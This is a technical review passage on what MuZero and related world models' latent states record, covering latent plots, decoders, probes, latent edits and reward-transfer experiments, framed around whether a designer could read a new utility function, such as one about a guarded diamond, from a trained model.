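A trained MuZero network may record features that have no bearing on reward, even though its loss doesn't require it to. Since 2020, researchers have examined trained networks by plotting their latents, decoding them into pictures, and making the agent plan in ways its training didn't cover. This work has revealed a good deal about the features that affect reward but very little about any others.

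### A car in a valley

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), by Joery de Vries, Ken Voskuil and colleagues, plots MuZero's latents on MountainCar, a task with a state small enough to draw. An underpowered car rocks back and forth in a valley until it can climb out to a goal. Its position and velocity make up the whole state, and the encoder receives both directly. Each plotted latent had only four numbers. MuZero rescales every latent so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1, which leaves two numbers free to vary, just enough to represent a position and a velocity.

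At the start of training, nearly all latents lay in one small region, and they spread out as the agent learned. Near the end of training, de Vries and colleagues encoded a full grid of the car's positions and velocities and plotted the latents in three dimensions. The grid had become a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others, but it was still largely recognisable. This structure emerged even though no term in the loss compares a latent with the car's state.

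On the original grid, a high-value state can be next to a low-value one, but their latents are far apart. De Vries and colleagues attribute this to the dynamics, since the car has to take a long route between these two states, whereas states it can move between quickly have latents that are close together. In MountainCar, those states also have similar values, so we can't tell from the plots whether the arrangement follows the dynamics or just the expected reward.

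These results fit the view that predicting reward leads a network to track the world, but MountainCar is an easy test of it. Position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches the goal, so the loss already favours latents that record them. The task has no feature that, like the colour of the painted walls, never affects reward. De Vries and colleagues also didn't measure how accurately a probe could read the car's position.

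The latents that g predicts during planning were quite different from those that h encodes from real observations. The researchers traced a successful run through the latent space twice, once by encoding every observation with h, and once by encoding only the first observation and then applying g to the recorded actions. If h and g represented states in the same way, the two paths would coincide. Instead, the predicted path ran through a completely different region, as it did in repeated experiments.

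A utility function fitted to encoded latents could therefore go badly wrong on predicted ones. But a latent in a different region may still hold the same information in another form. De Vries and colleagues tested this with a blindfold, letting the agent see a real observation only every so many steps and rely on predicted latents in between. Plain MuZero still solved MountainCar with 10 steps between observations, although training had unrolled its model for only three. So g must carry forward enough about the car to act on, and a designer might be able to read it by fitting a second probe to predicted latents. (The blindfold results come from a single run of each version.)

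The study also tested two additions to the loss, self-prediction with a stop-gradient and reconstruction of the real observation from predicted latents. Both brought the two paths closer together, and self-prediction made them nearly coincide. Both sped up learning on MountainCar, where reward is rare, though all versions reached the same final score. Neither helped on CartPole, where rewards are frequent. One agent with self-prediction still solved MountainCar with 200 steps between observations, the length of a whole episode.

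### Redrawing the board from the latent

Games with larger states need a decoder to show what the latent contains. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a board game won by getting five stones in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. For each game, they used a decoder to reconstruct the board or screen from the latent.

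The decoder trained together with the rest of the network, and its errors changed the latents. In the Atari games, the loss also included self-prediction. The study therefore shows how much of the picture MuZero can hold when the loss penalises leaving it out, and how well that content persists through planning. It can't show what latents contain when reward, value and policy are the only targets.

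Adding the decoder had no consistent effect on play. The agents with a decoder were 89 rating points stronger at Go, enough to win about 62 per cent of games, and 49 points stronger at Gomoku. They scored 359 in Breakout, compared with 383 for agents without one, and 4,529 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 3,733. Both kinds of agent scored about 20 in Pong.

For positions from recent play, the decoded boards showed the stones correctly. The Atari pictures had roughly the right outlines, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry and the ball in Breakout was missing. An agent can hardly score 359 in Breakout without tracking the ball, so the latents must contain something about where it is. As in the ball-and-cup task, omitting such a small object adds little to the decoder's reconstruction error, so its absence from the picture is weak evidence that the latent lacks it.

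Guei and colleagues also gave the final networks positions from the start of training, when the agents had played very differently. The decoders drew blurry stones that weren't on the board and left out bricks, ghosts and balls. This is a problem for detecting tampering, because the agent may have rarely visited the tampered state.

The decoded pictures also blurred as the model unrolled. In Go and Gomoku, the boards stayed accurate for a few predicted steps but were blurry by step 20. They still followed the general course of the real game when the model unrolled from the first move to the last. The Atari screens deteriorated sooner, especially the small and moving objects and the score at the edge of the screen. They stayed close to the real screens for only five predicted steps, the number used in training.

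The blurring doesn't separate features that matter for reward from those that don't. Both the score display and the ball blurred. The score display is the closest thing in these games to an irrelevant feature, since its digits have little effect on what happens next, but the ball matters a great deal.

Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder loss, which gives the best clue to what the latents would hold without a decoder. In Go, the decoded boards were clear at every weight from 0.1 to 2, though at weights below 1 a few stones were misplaced around a ko, where the rules forbid an immediate recapture. In Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, and self-prediction made them clearer still. So the Go latents may hold most of the board even without the decoder loss, while much of the picture in the Breakout latents seems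 to come from it.

Even this is uncertain, because a lower weight also slows the decoder's learning, so a bad picture may only mean that the decoder is poorly trained. A clean experiment would be to train MuZero on its usual loss, freeze the network, and train a decoder on its latents. Guei and colleagues could have done this for the two board games, where they trained networks without a decoder to compare playing strength, but they didn't decode from those networks.

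### Beyond the end of the game

MuZero's search can continue after a game is over. In a Gomoku search tree, some branches put a stone on an occupied point, and in another, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The boards decoded from the latents in these branches became blurry, but the predicted value still favoured Black and didn't change when White completed its row.

Guei and colleagues unrolled the model for 100 steps past the end of each of 500 games, and the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, training treats a finished game as a state that never changes. The network therefore learns to keep predicting the same result, which explains why the values stay accurate after the game ends.

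In these branches, the latent kept information about who won for longer than information about where the stones were. The sceptic would expect this. It would be a problem for a designer whose utility function counted stones, because the function would be using unreliable information about the stones while the old value prediction was still correct. These branches become more common towards the end of a game and when the search tree is large.

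The search also partly protects value predictions against errors by averaging them over many nodes. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 predicted values had much smaller errors than single predictions, probably because some predictions were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. Errors in a stone-counting function would cancel only if its overestimates and underestimates also balanced, and MuZero's training does nothing to balance them.

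### Search in Go, and search without the policy

For networks trained on MuZero's own loss, without a decoder, most of the evidence comes from how well they plan. The most impressive is still Schrittwieser and colleagues' result in Go, where MuZero's search performed about as well as AlphaZero's even when it ran about a hundred times longer than in training. Long searches chain many predictions together, so this result is evidence about predicted latents as well as encoded ones.

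In Atari, by contrast, the average score over all 57 games rose slightly as the search increased to 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training, and then levelled off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, directly measured how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts rewards. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, all with deterministic rules and without a decoder or self-prediction. For a given state and sequence of actions, they added up the discounted rewards that the model predicted and compared the total with the one from the real environment. This comparison did not use the value network, so the errors came from the model alone.

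When the agents followed their own policies, the errors were close to zero over short horizons. They grew steadily as the horizon approached the longest one used in training, which was five steps in Breakout and ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. Errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

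To test whether these models could support planning from scratch, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This search worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search in the real environment. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

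The failure in Lunar Lander is stronger evidence against the learned model than the failure in Breakout. Removing the policy's guidance hurt search with the learned model more than search with the true model in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout, so the search itself may be partly responsible for the Breakout failure.

These results are compatible with MuZero's success in Go, where the policy network guided the search and the value network evaluated the positions it reached. The model therefore had to be accurate mainly for moves that were already likely under the policy. He et al. instead tested the model on its own. In Cart Pole, they also confirmed that the policy steers the search towards action sequences for which the model's predictions are more accurate. A planner with a new utility function would often need to evaluate actions that the old policy avoids, for which the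 model's predictions are least accurate.

### How much planning contributes

MuZero's scores depend on its policy network as well as on planning with its model. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these contributions on eight tasks in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. MuZero uses search to provide targets for training the policy, to choose the actions that generate training data, and to choose actions when the agent is tested. The researchers trained versions that used a full search for only some of these purposes.

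The table shows scores on five of the eight tasks for agents that didn't search when tested. Scores are scaled so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

| Task | Full search for targets only | Full search for data only | Full search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| 9×9 Go | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 69 | 0 | 88 |
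| Ms. Pacman | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| Hero (exploring a mine) | 92 | 109 | 100 |
| Median of all eight tasks | 69 | 67 | 90 |

A version that looked only one step ahead during training and didn't search when tested had a median score of 47. So the model is useful mostly during training. On six of the eight tasks, an agent that stopped searching after training kept at least 87 per cent of full MuZero's score. Only Acrobot and Go depended strongly on search at test time.

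Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first one, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, where the agent has five actions, a search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one with the highest predicted value. This did much worse than following the policy network without search. Since the simulator was perfect, the fault lay with the value network, whose estimates are unreliable after actions the agent rarely takes, and improving the model alone would not fix this.

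In a separate test on five tasks, Hamrick and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing observations. Scores started rising sooner on four of the tasks, but final scores hardly changed. Like the other score comparisons, this doesn't show whether the latents gained any information that doesn't affect reward.

### What a probe can show

A probe tests what latents contain more directly than a score does. If a probe trained on some latents can predict a feature from new ones, the new latents contain information about that feature. How much we can conclude from this depends on how the probe computes its prediction.

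A probe may read something other than the feature it was trained to detect. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that learn to simulate the screens of Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the positions of objects and the score, and more complex probes did only slightly better. The score hardly matters for play, and the probe results don't establish that the models record it separately. In Breakout the score rises as bricks disappear, so a probe could estimate it from the missing bricks. A designer's probe for diamonds could likewise respond to whatever usually accompanies a diamond. IRIS and DIAMOND also learn from images, so we can't infer from their latents what reward alone would preserve.

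The probe may also have computed the answer itself. A large probe that receives a nearly complete copy of the screen can compute many things that the network does not. Researchers guard against this by using small, linear probes and comparing them with probes that receive the raw observation.

A network may not use the information that a linear probe can decode from its internal state. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the directions that the probes relied on from the network's internal state changed its behaviour little, about as much as removing random directions did.

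Even well-organised, accurate representations don't guarantee good planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares several world models on PushT, a task in which a T-shaped block must be pushed into place. In four of them, linear probes explained 89 or 90 per cent of the variation in the state, but success rates ranged from 49 to 93 per cent.

### Changing the latent

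Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the network and checking whether the output changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the best-known example, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. A probe could read the colour of each square from the network's internal state with an error rate of about 2 per cent. The researchers then altered that state so that the probe read one square differently, while the list of moves stayed the same. If the network's predictions shift to moves that are legal on the altered board, it is using its record of the board.

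*MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the test on networks that had learned more than one version of Othello. A probe made for one version could edit the board in another almost as well as that version's own probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. Comparing probe directions is therefore a poor way to tell whether two codes are interchangeable. A designer who worries that h and g encode diamonds differently would learn more by trying an edit.

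The Othello networks learned from lists of moves, not from reward. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on an agent that learned Sokoban from reward. Unlike MuZero, the agent has no separate world model or tree search, only a recurrent network that updates its internal state several times before each move.

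For each square of the 8-by-8 grid, researchers trained one probe to predict whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction, and another to predict whether it would later push a box off the square, and which way. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that the network stores for that square, and both did far better than probes given the raw observation. Drawn as arrows, the predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving, so it was apparently improving its plan while it waited.

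Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it had to push a box along either a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a direction for the first step of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with similar ones based on random directions.

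| Layer of the network | Walking route, probe | Walking route, random | Box route, probe | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random edits often worked too, so the probe's success rates somewhat overstate its effect, but in the third layer the difference between the probe's edits and the random ones is too large to dismiss.

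Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions about a Sokoban network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a plan in the network's internal state that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced part of the mechanism to the weights that extend a plan from one square to the next. These weights encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned transition model.

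These results strengthen the case for reward as a training signal. The loss had no terms for boxes, routes or the effects of moves, yet the networks learned to represent them in a form that people can read and edit. But everything the probes found helps to solve the puzzle, so the sceptic can accept all of it.

Researchers have found similar content in networks of AlphaZero's type. Bush and colleagues cite a 2022 study by McGrath and others as one of the studies that found concepts that linear probes can read. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports that work from 2024 showed that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero encodes the best move several turns ahead, and that its output depends on this in some positions. But AlphaZero is given the rules, so its network only has to evaluate the true position at each node of the search tree. Probing such a network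 can suggest what MuZero's encoder h might preserve, but it can't show whether that content would remain after repeated predictions by g.

### The test that MuZero still needs

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider came closer to testing predicted latents when they planned with TD-MPC2's latent dynamics alone. They decoded the physical state from each predicted latent, and the planner chose actions using a cost function of that state. This is much like attaching a designer's utility function to a finished model.

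When the agent was trained on the physical state, the planner scored about 900 on both the pendulum and pole-balancing tasks, as much as the original agent. When the agent was trained on images, the planner scored only about 550 and 400. Without value estimates, the planner also had to look at least 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing the pendulum or pole up, while the original agent looked three steps ahead and used its value network to estimate later rewards. Plain MuZero, which lacks TD-MPC2's self-prediction, would probably do worse.

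No one appears to have published an intervention on MuZero's own latents. A basic experiment would edit the latent at the root of the search, for instance so that a probe decodes a Go board with one stone moved, and check whether the search picks a move that suits the altered board. As in the Sokoban experiments, random edits of the same size would be the control.

This version of the test would fail for a feature that doesn't affect reward, even if the model represented the feature perfectly. Suppose a latent records that the walls are red, and a researcher changes the record to blue. The agent's choice should stay the same, because the colour doesn't affect reward. The test has to measure the model's next predictions instead. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) takes this approach with other world models, testing whether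 a small change to the internal state can start and sustain a different imagined future.

The researcher would apply g to the edited latent, then decode the wall colour from the result with a probe fitted to predicted latents. The decoded colour should still be blue after an imagined step towards the door, but red after an imagined coat of red paint. If it never changes, planning will show no benefit from painting.

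## Whether the latents still serve when the reward changes

A designer who attaches a new utility function to a trained model in effect changes the reward. Researchers make the same change when they train an agent on one task, keep its latents, and give it a second task in the same environment. The latents should work for both tasks if they represent the world, but if they record only what mattered for the first reward, they should fail when the second reward depends on something else.

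Changing the reward is a fair test of the latents, but the results are easy to misread. An agent can fail because it never encounters the new reward or because it hadn't learned the first task well. It can also succeed because both rewards depend on the same features. For example, moving the goal in a maze changes the best route from almost everywhere, but the agent needs to know its own position in both cases. The most informative tests use a new reward that depends on a feature that didn't affect the old one.

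### Predicting values and predicting reward sequences

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of latent. A value-predictive latent is enough to compute the value of each action under one particular policy. A reward-predictive latent is enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions:

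$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_t\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_t\right]=g_t(\phi(s),a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Here φ(s) is the latent for state s, and the equation must hold for every state and every sequence. This condition forced the model to track the cart's velocity.

In one of their examples, an agent can take action a or b in two states, A and B. Under a random policy, each action has the same value in A as in B, so a latent that predicts value for that policy can merge the two states. But the best action is a in A and b in B, so an agent that can't tell the states apart can't act optimally in both. A reward-predictive latent must separate them, because taking b once and then a repeatedly earns rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and so on from A, but 0, 1, 1 and so on from B.

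Lehnert and Littman tested value-predictive and reward-predictive latents on a grid of 100 squares, which they compressed into 50 latents. They then changed the rewards and transitions and let the agent learn again with the old latents. The value-predictive latents had merged squares with similar values in the first task, including two corners that needed different moves in the second. With a hand-built version of these latents, the agent hadn't finished the second task after 5,000 steps, although a good policy takes at most 22 steps. The reward-predictive latents had merged neighbouring squares, so they roughly preserved the agent's location. With them, the agent needed less data to find a good policy than an agent that learned about each square separately.

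MuZero falls between the two kinds. It predicts individual rewards as well as values, but only for action sequences in its records and only for a few steps ahead.

### The combination lock

The grid is an easy case, since location matters for any goal. Lehnert and Littman's other experiment changes which features matter. An agent turns the three dials of a lock, each numbered 0 to 4, so there are 125 states. One dial is broken and spins at random. In both test locks, the left dial also turns in the opposite direction from before.

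| Lock | Broken dial | Combination that earns the reward | Learning speed with the old reward-predictive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Right | Left 4, middle 4 | – |
| Test 1 | Right | Left 2, middle 3 | Much faster than without compression |
| Test 2 | Middle | Left 2, right 3 | Slower than without compression |

The right dial doesn't affect reward in the training lock, so a reward-predictive latent can omit it, which leaves 25 latents. In the first test lock, the same two dials matter, but the winning combination and the left dial's direction are different. The agent still learned almost as fast as one with a hand-written rule to ignore the right dial.

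In the second test lock, the right dial matters, but the latents don't record it. The combinations (2, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 4) share a latent, although only the first wins. The latents still record the middle dial, which is now just noise. Value-predictive latents from the training lock slowed learning in both tests.

This result supports the sceptic, because a utility function that depended on the right dial could not be computed from the latent. But Lehnert and Littman note that a reward-predictive latent could in principle be different for every state, and that they kept the number of dimensions low to make states share a latent. The experiment therefore shows that a latent trained on reward can lose information about the right dial, but not that it must. A large MuZero network might keep that information because it has the capacity.

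Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022), in *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, tested the idea again with images of handwritten digits. Their lock had ten digits on each dial, and their algorithm reduced its 1,000 combinations to 100 latents, again ignoring the right dial. They froze the network that computed the latents and retrained only a final layer on three new locks. On all three, the resulting agent did better than one that started from scratch and one that started from the full network trained on the old lock.

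One of the new locks had a broken left dial, so the right dial now mattered. The frozen latents omitted the right dial, yet they helped even more on this lock than on the other two. Lehnert and colleagues explain that the agent learned to set the middle dial to 9 and then keep turning the right one until the reward came, so it didn't need to know the right dial's position. An agent can therefore do well on a new reward even if its latents omit a feature that reward depends on. A designer who relied on the score alone would wrongly conclude that the latents record the right dial.

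### New scenes and new rewards

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero itself on two kinds of novelty. In procedural generalization, the agent meets new levels or scenes with largely the same reward, while in task generalization, the environment stays the same and the reward changes.

The test on new scenes used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. On a scale from 0 for the lowest possible score to 1 for the highest, plain MuZero averaged 0.50. Adding reconstruction raised the average to 0.57, while adding self-prediction instead raised it to 0.64. A contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell real future observations from unrelated ones, raised it to 0.63. These extra signals made little difference when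 the agents trained on only ten levels.

Anand and colleagues also ran a test that Guei and colleagues had not, training a decoder on plain MuZero's latents without letting the decoder's errors change the latents. In the game Chaser, the latent for the current screen recorded the character's position precisely, but the latent predicted five steps ahead did not. When MuZero was trained with a reconstruction loss, the predicted latents kept the position. The character's position clearly affects reward, so plain MuZero's model had lost information relevant to its own task. The comparison covers only two games and was judged by eye, but it suggests that in varied environments reward may be too weak a signal for a model to learn even the dynamics that affect reward.

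The test with new rewards used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object. The agent trains on 10 tasks in the ML-10 benchmark and on 45 in ML-45, and is then tested on tasks it hasn't seen. The table gives success rates for MuZero, MuZero with reconstruction, and a similar agent without a model.

| Benchmark and test | No model | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
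|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10, training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| ML-10, new tasks at once | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| ML-10, new tasks after more training | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| ML-45, training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| ML-45, new tasks at once | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| ML-45, new tasks after more training | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

In ML-10, MuZero's success rate fell from 97.6 to 26.5 per cent when the tasks changed. Anand and colleagues suggest that a model trained on task rewards may over-represent the features that matter for those tasks, so value-equivalent models "may be poorly suited to task generalization". They also offer three other explanations: the training data come mostly from situations that matter for the old tasks, the agent has to discover the new reward by exploring, and its memory covers only 15 frames.

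The reconstruction results are evidence against lost information as the main cause. If the latents lacked something that the new tasks needed, training them to preserve the image should have helped. Anand and colleagues also penalised the worst error on any single pixel to stop the decoder from leaving out small objects. Reconstruction hardly changed the immediate success rates. It led to slightly higher success after more training, but the agents with reconstruction did no better over that training as a whole.

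The low immediate success rates are also weak evidence about the latents, because nobody told the agent what the new task was. An agent with a perfect record of every object on the table could still push one it was supposed to pick up. Further training removed most of the gap, and agents trained on the old tasks learned the new ones faster than agents starting from scratch.

### Writing the new reward down

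A designer with a utility function doesn't need the agent to discover it. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, built an agent that accepts a new reward directly. They started with DreamerV3 and made its reward prediction pass through a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates in a maze. The model predicts these properties from the latent, and an explicit rule turns them into a reward. If reaching a goal at (x_g, y_g) earns 1, then

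$$P(r=1\mid z)=P(x=x_g\mid z)\,P(y=y_g\mid z)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the first coordinate and 80 per cent to the second, the expected reward is 0.72. The designer moves the goal by changing two numbers in the rule.

Tamassia and colleagues trained the agent to reach a goal in one room of a maze and then moved the goal to the opposite room. They also moved the target positions in Sokoban after training. When every state in the training data was labelled with its true properties, the agent planned successfully for the new goals in 75.6 per cent of trials without further learning. When only a few states were labelled, such as the centres of the rooms, it succeeded in 69.6 per cent. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3 per cent, so most of the failures came from the search, not the model.

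The researchers also let agents learn a new policy inside the model. With full labels, the agent adapted almost at once in all five environments. Ordinary DreamerV3 succeeded only in the smallest maze, and only when its whole world model kept training, even though they had given it the new rewards for its old recordings. But DreamerV3 hadn't reliably learned the original task in two of the five environments, so its failures there don't show that its latents lacked the necessary information.

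The labels matter because reward alone doesn't give the named properties their intended meaning. Suppose the goal is always in the top right room. A network that predicts the right coordinates in that room and the same wrong coordinates everywhere else would predict every reward correctly. If the goal then moved to those wrong coordinates, the agent would expect a reward almost everywhere. Tamassia and colleagues call such solutions "symbolic shortcuts".

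For the diamond room, the labels would come from people who had checked on the diamond. These labels would train the latent to keep information about the diamond and also give the designer a way to read that information. But the method works only for rewards that depend on properties the designer named before training. If a later reward depends on something else, the designer has no ready way to use any useful information the latent may contain about it.

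### Rewards that share features

Successor features offer another way to change the reward without learning everything again. The method assumes that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of the same features φ, with weights w. For a given policy π, the agent learns how much of each feature to expect in future, with the usual discounting, and multiplies by the weights:

$$r=\phi\cdot w,\qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\phi_{t}\right],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

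Suppose the features count the diamonds and rocks an agent delivers. One policy yields discounted totals of 2 diamonds and 1 rock, and another yields 1 diamond and 4 rocks. If the reward is 1 for each object, the policies are worth 3 and 5, so the agent should choose the second. If the designer changes the reward to +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, the policies are worth 1 and −3. The agent should now choose the first, and it can work this out without any new experience.

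A latent trained only on the first reward has to encode just the 3 and the 5. The 3 could stand for two diamonds and a rock, or for three rocks. Training on the second reward adds the value 1 for the same policy, and the two equations (diamonds plus rocks is 3, diamonds minus rocks is 1) give 2 diamonds and 1 rock. The latent now contains enough information to evaluate that policy for any weights on diamonds and rocks.

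Training on many rewards can make a reward-trained latent more general, just as adding functions to the value-equivalence condition constrains more of the model. But rewards for diamonds and rocks, however many, would not require the latent to record the colour of the walls. A reward for delivering a diamond and a rock together would need its own feature, because it isn't a weighted sum of the two counts.

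The rewards also have to measure different things. In the fully tampered room, a second reward would help only if it depended on something that still showed the tampering, such as the camera image.

Successor features are also limited because each set belongs to one policy. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes them as stored answers to certain questions about the future, quicker to use than a model but less flexible. If the best policy for the new reward visits states the old policies avoided, new weights on the same features won't reveal it. A world model can in principle evaluate any policy, but He and colleagues found that MuZero's model is least accurate for the actions its old policy avoids.

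*Robust Successor Features* (2026) measured how variety in training affects a model's error. The experiment varied the reward for each step and the dynamics, here the probability that a step works as intended. A model trained with a single step reward of −0.1 was accurate near that value, but its error rose sharply farther from it and averaged 0.263. Training on varied rewards but fixed dynamics gave an average error of 0.186, and varying both gave 0.063.

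### World models trained on many tasks

*TD-MPC2* (2023) trained single world models with up to 317 million parameters on 80 robot tasks, but described adapting such models to new tasks as "very much an open research problem".

Three years later, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents on 200 tasks, including locomotion, object handling and arcade games, and tested them on 28 others. One agent, Newt, plans with a world model. The other, MR.Q, trains its latents to predict the next latent and the reward but doesn't plan. Before any training on the new tasks, MR.Q averaged a normalized score of 0.13 and Newt 0.09. After 200,000 steps of practice on each task, MR.Q reached 0.62 and Newt 0.55.

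These agents receive a description of each task in words, so not knowing the task is a weaker explanation for their low initial scores than for MuZero's on Meta-World. Training on two hundred tasks was not enough to produce latents, values and policies that worked immediately on new ones. But the new tasks can differ from the old ones in their dynamics as well as their rewards, so the scores don't isolate the effect of a new reward. Since MR.Q did better without planning, much of what transfers seems to be in the latents.

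Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, separated the two kinds of change more carefully. They took TD-MPC2 models trained on 70 tasks and adapted them to 10 new ones. Each old task has its own learned code, a vector that adjusts every part of the model, including the encoder. After a short period of random exploration in the new task, the program finds the old code that best predicts the next latents and, separately, the one that best predicts rewards and values. The model can therefore start with the dynamics of one old task and the reward of another. This gave the agent a better start than any method they compared it with, though it still needed further training.

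These three world-model agents and MR.Q also train their latents to predict the next latent, so none of them isolates the effect of training on many rewards alone. The closest test is still ML-45, where plain MuZero trained on 45 rewards without self-prediction or reconstruction. It immediately succeeded on 17.7 per cent of new tasks, compared with 26.5 per cent after training on 10 rewards. This doesn't prove that variety hurts, because the two benchmarks hold out different tasks and MuZero had learned the 45 training tasks less well.

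Even if training on many rewards produced latents that recorded everything a designer needed, adapting the model to a new task could change how it encodes that information. To limit such changes, Shen and colleagues store recordings from the old tasks and penalise the adapted model if its latents, or its predictions of the next latent, move away from the original ones. A designer could use the same penalty to keep a utility function readable. But Shen and colleagues store only the recordings with the highest returns. In the diamond room, the register would always hold 1 in those recordings, so the penalty would do nothing to preserve the latents for an empty room where the register held 0.
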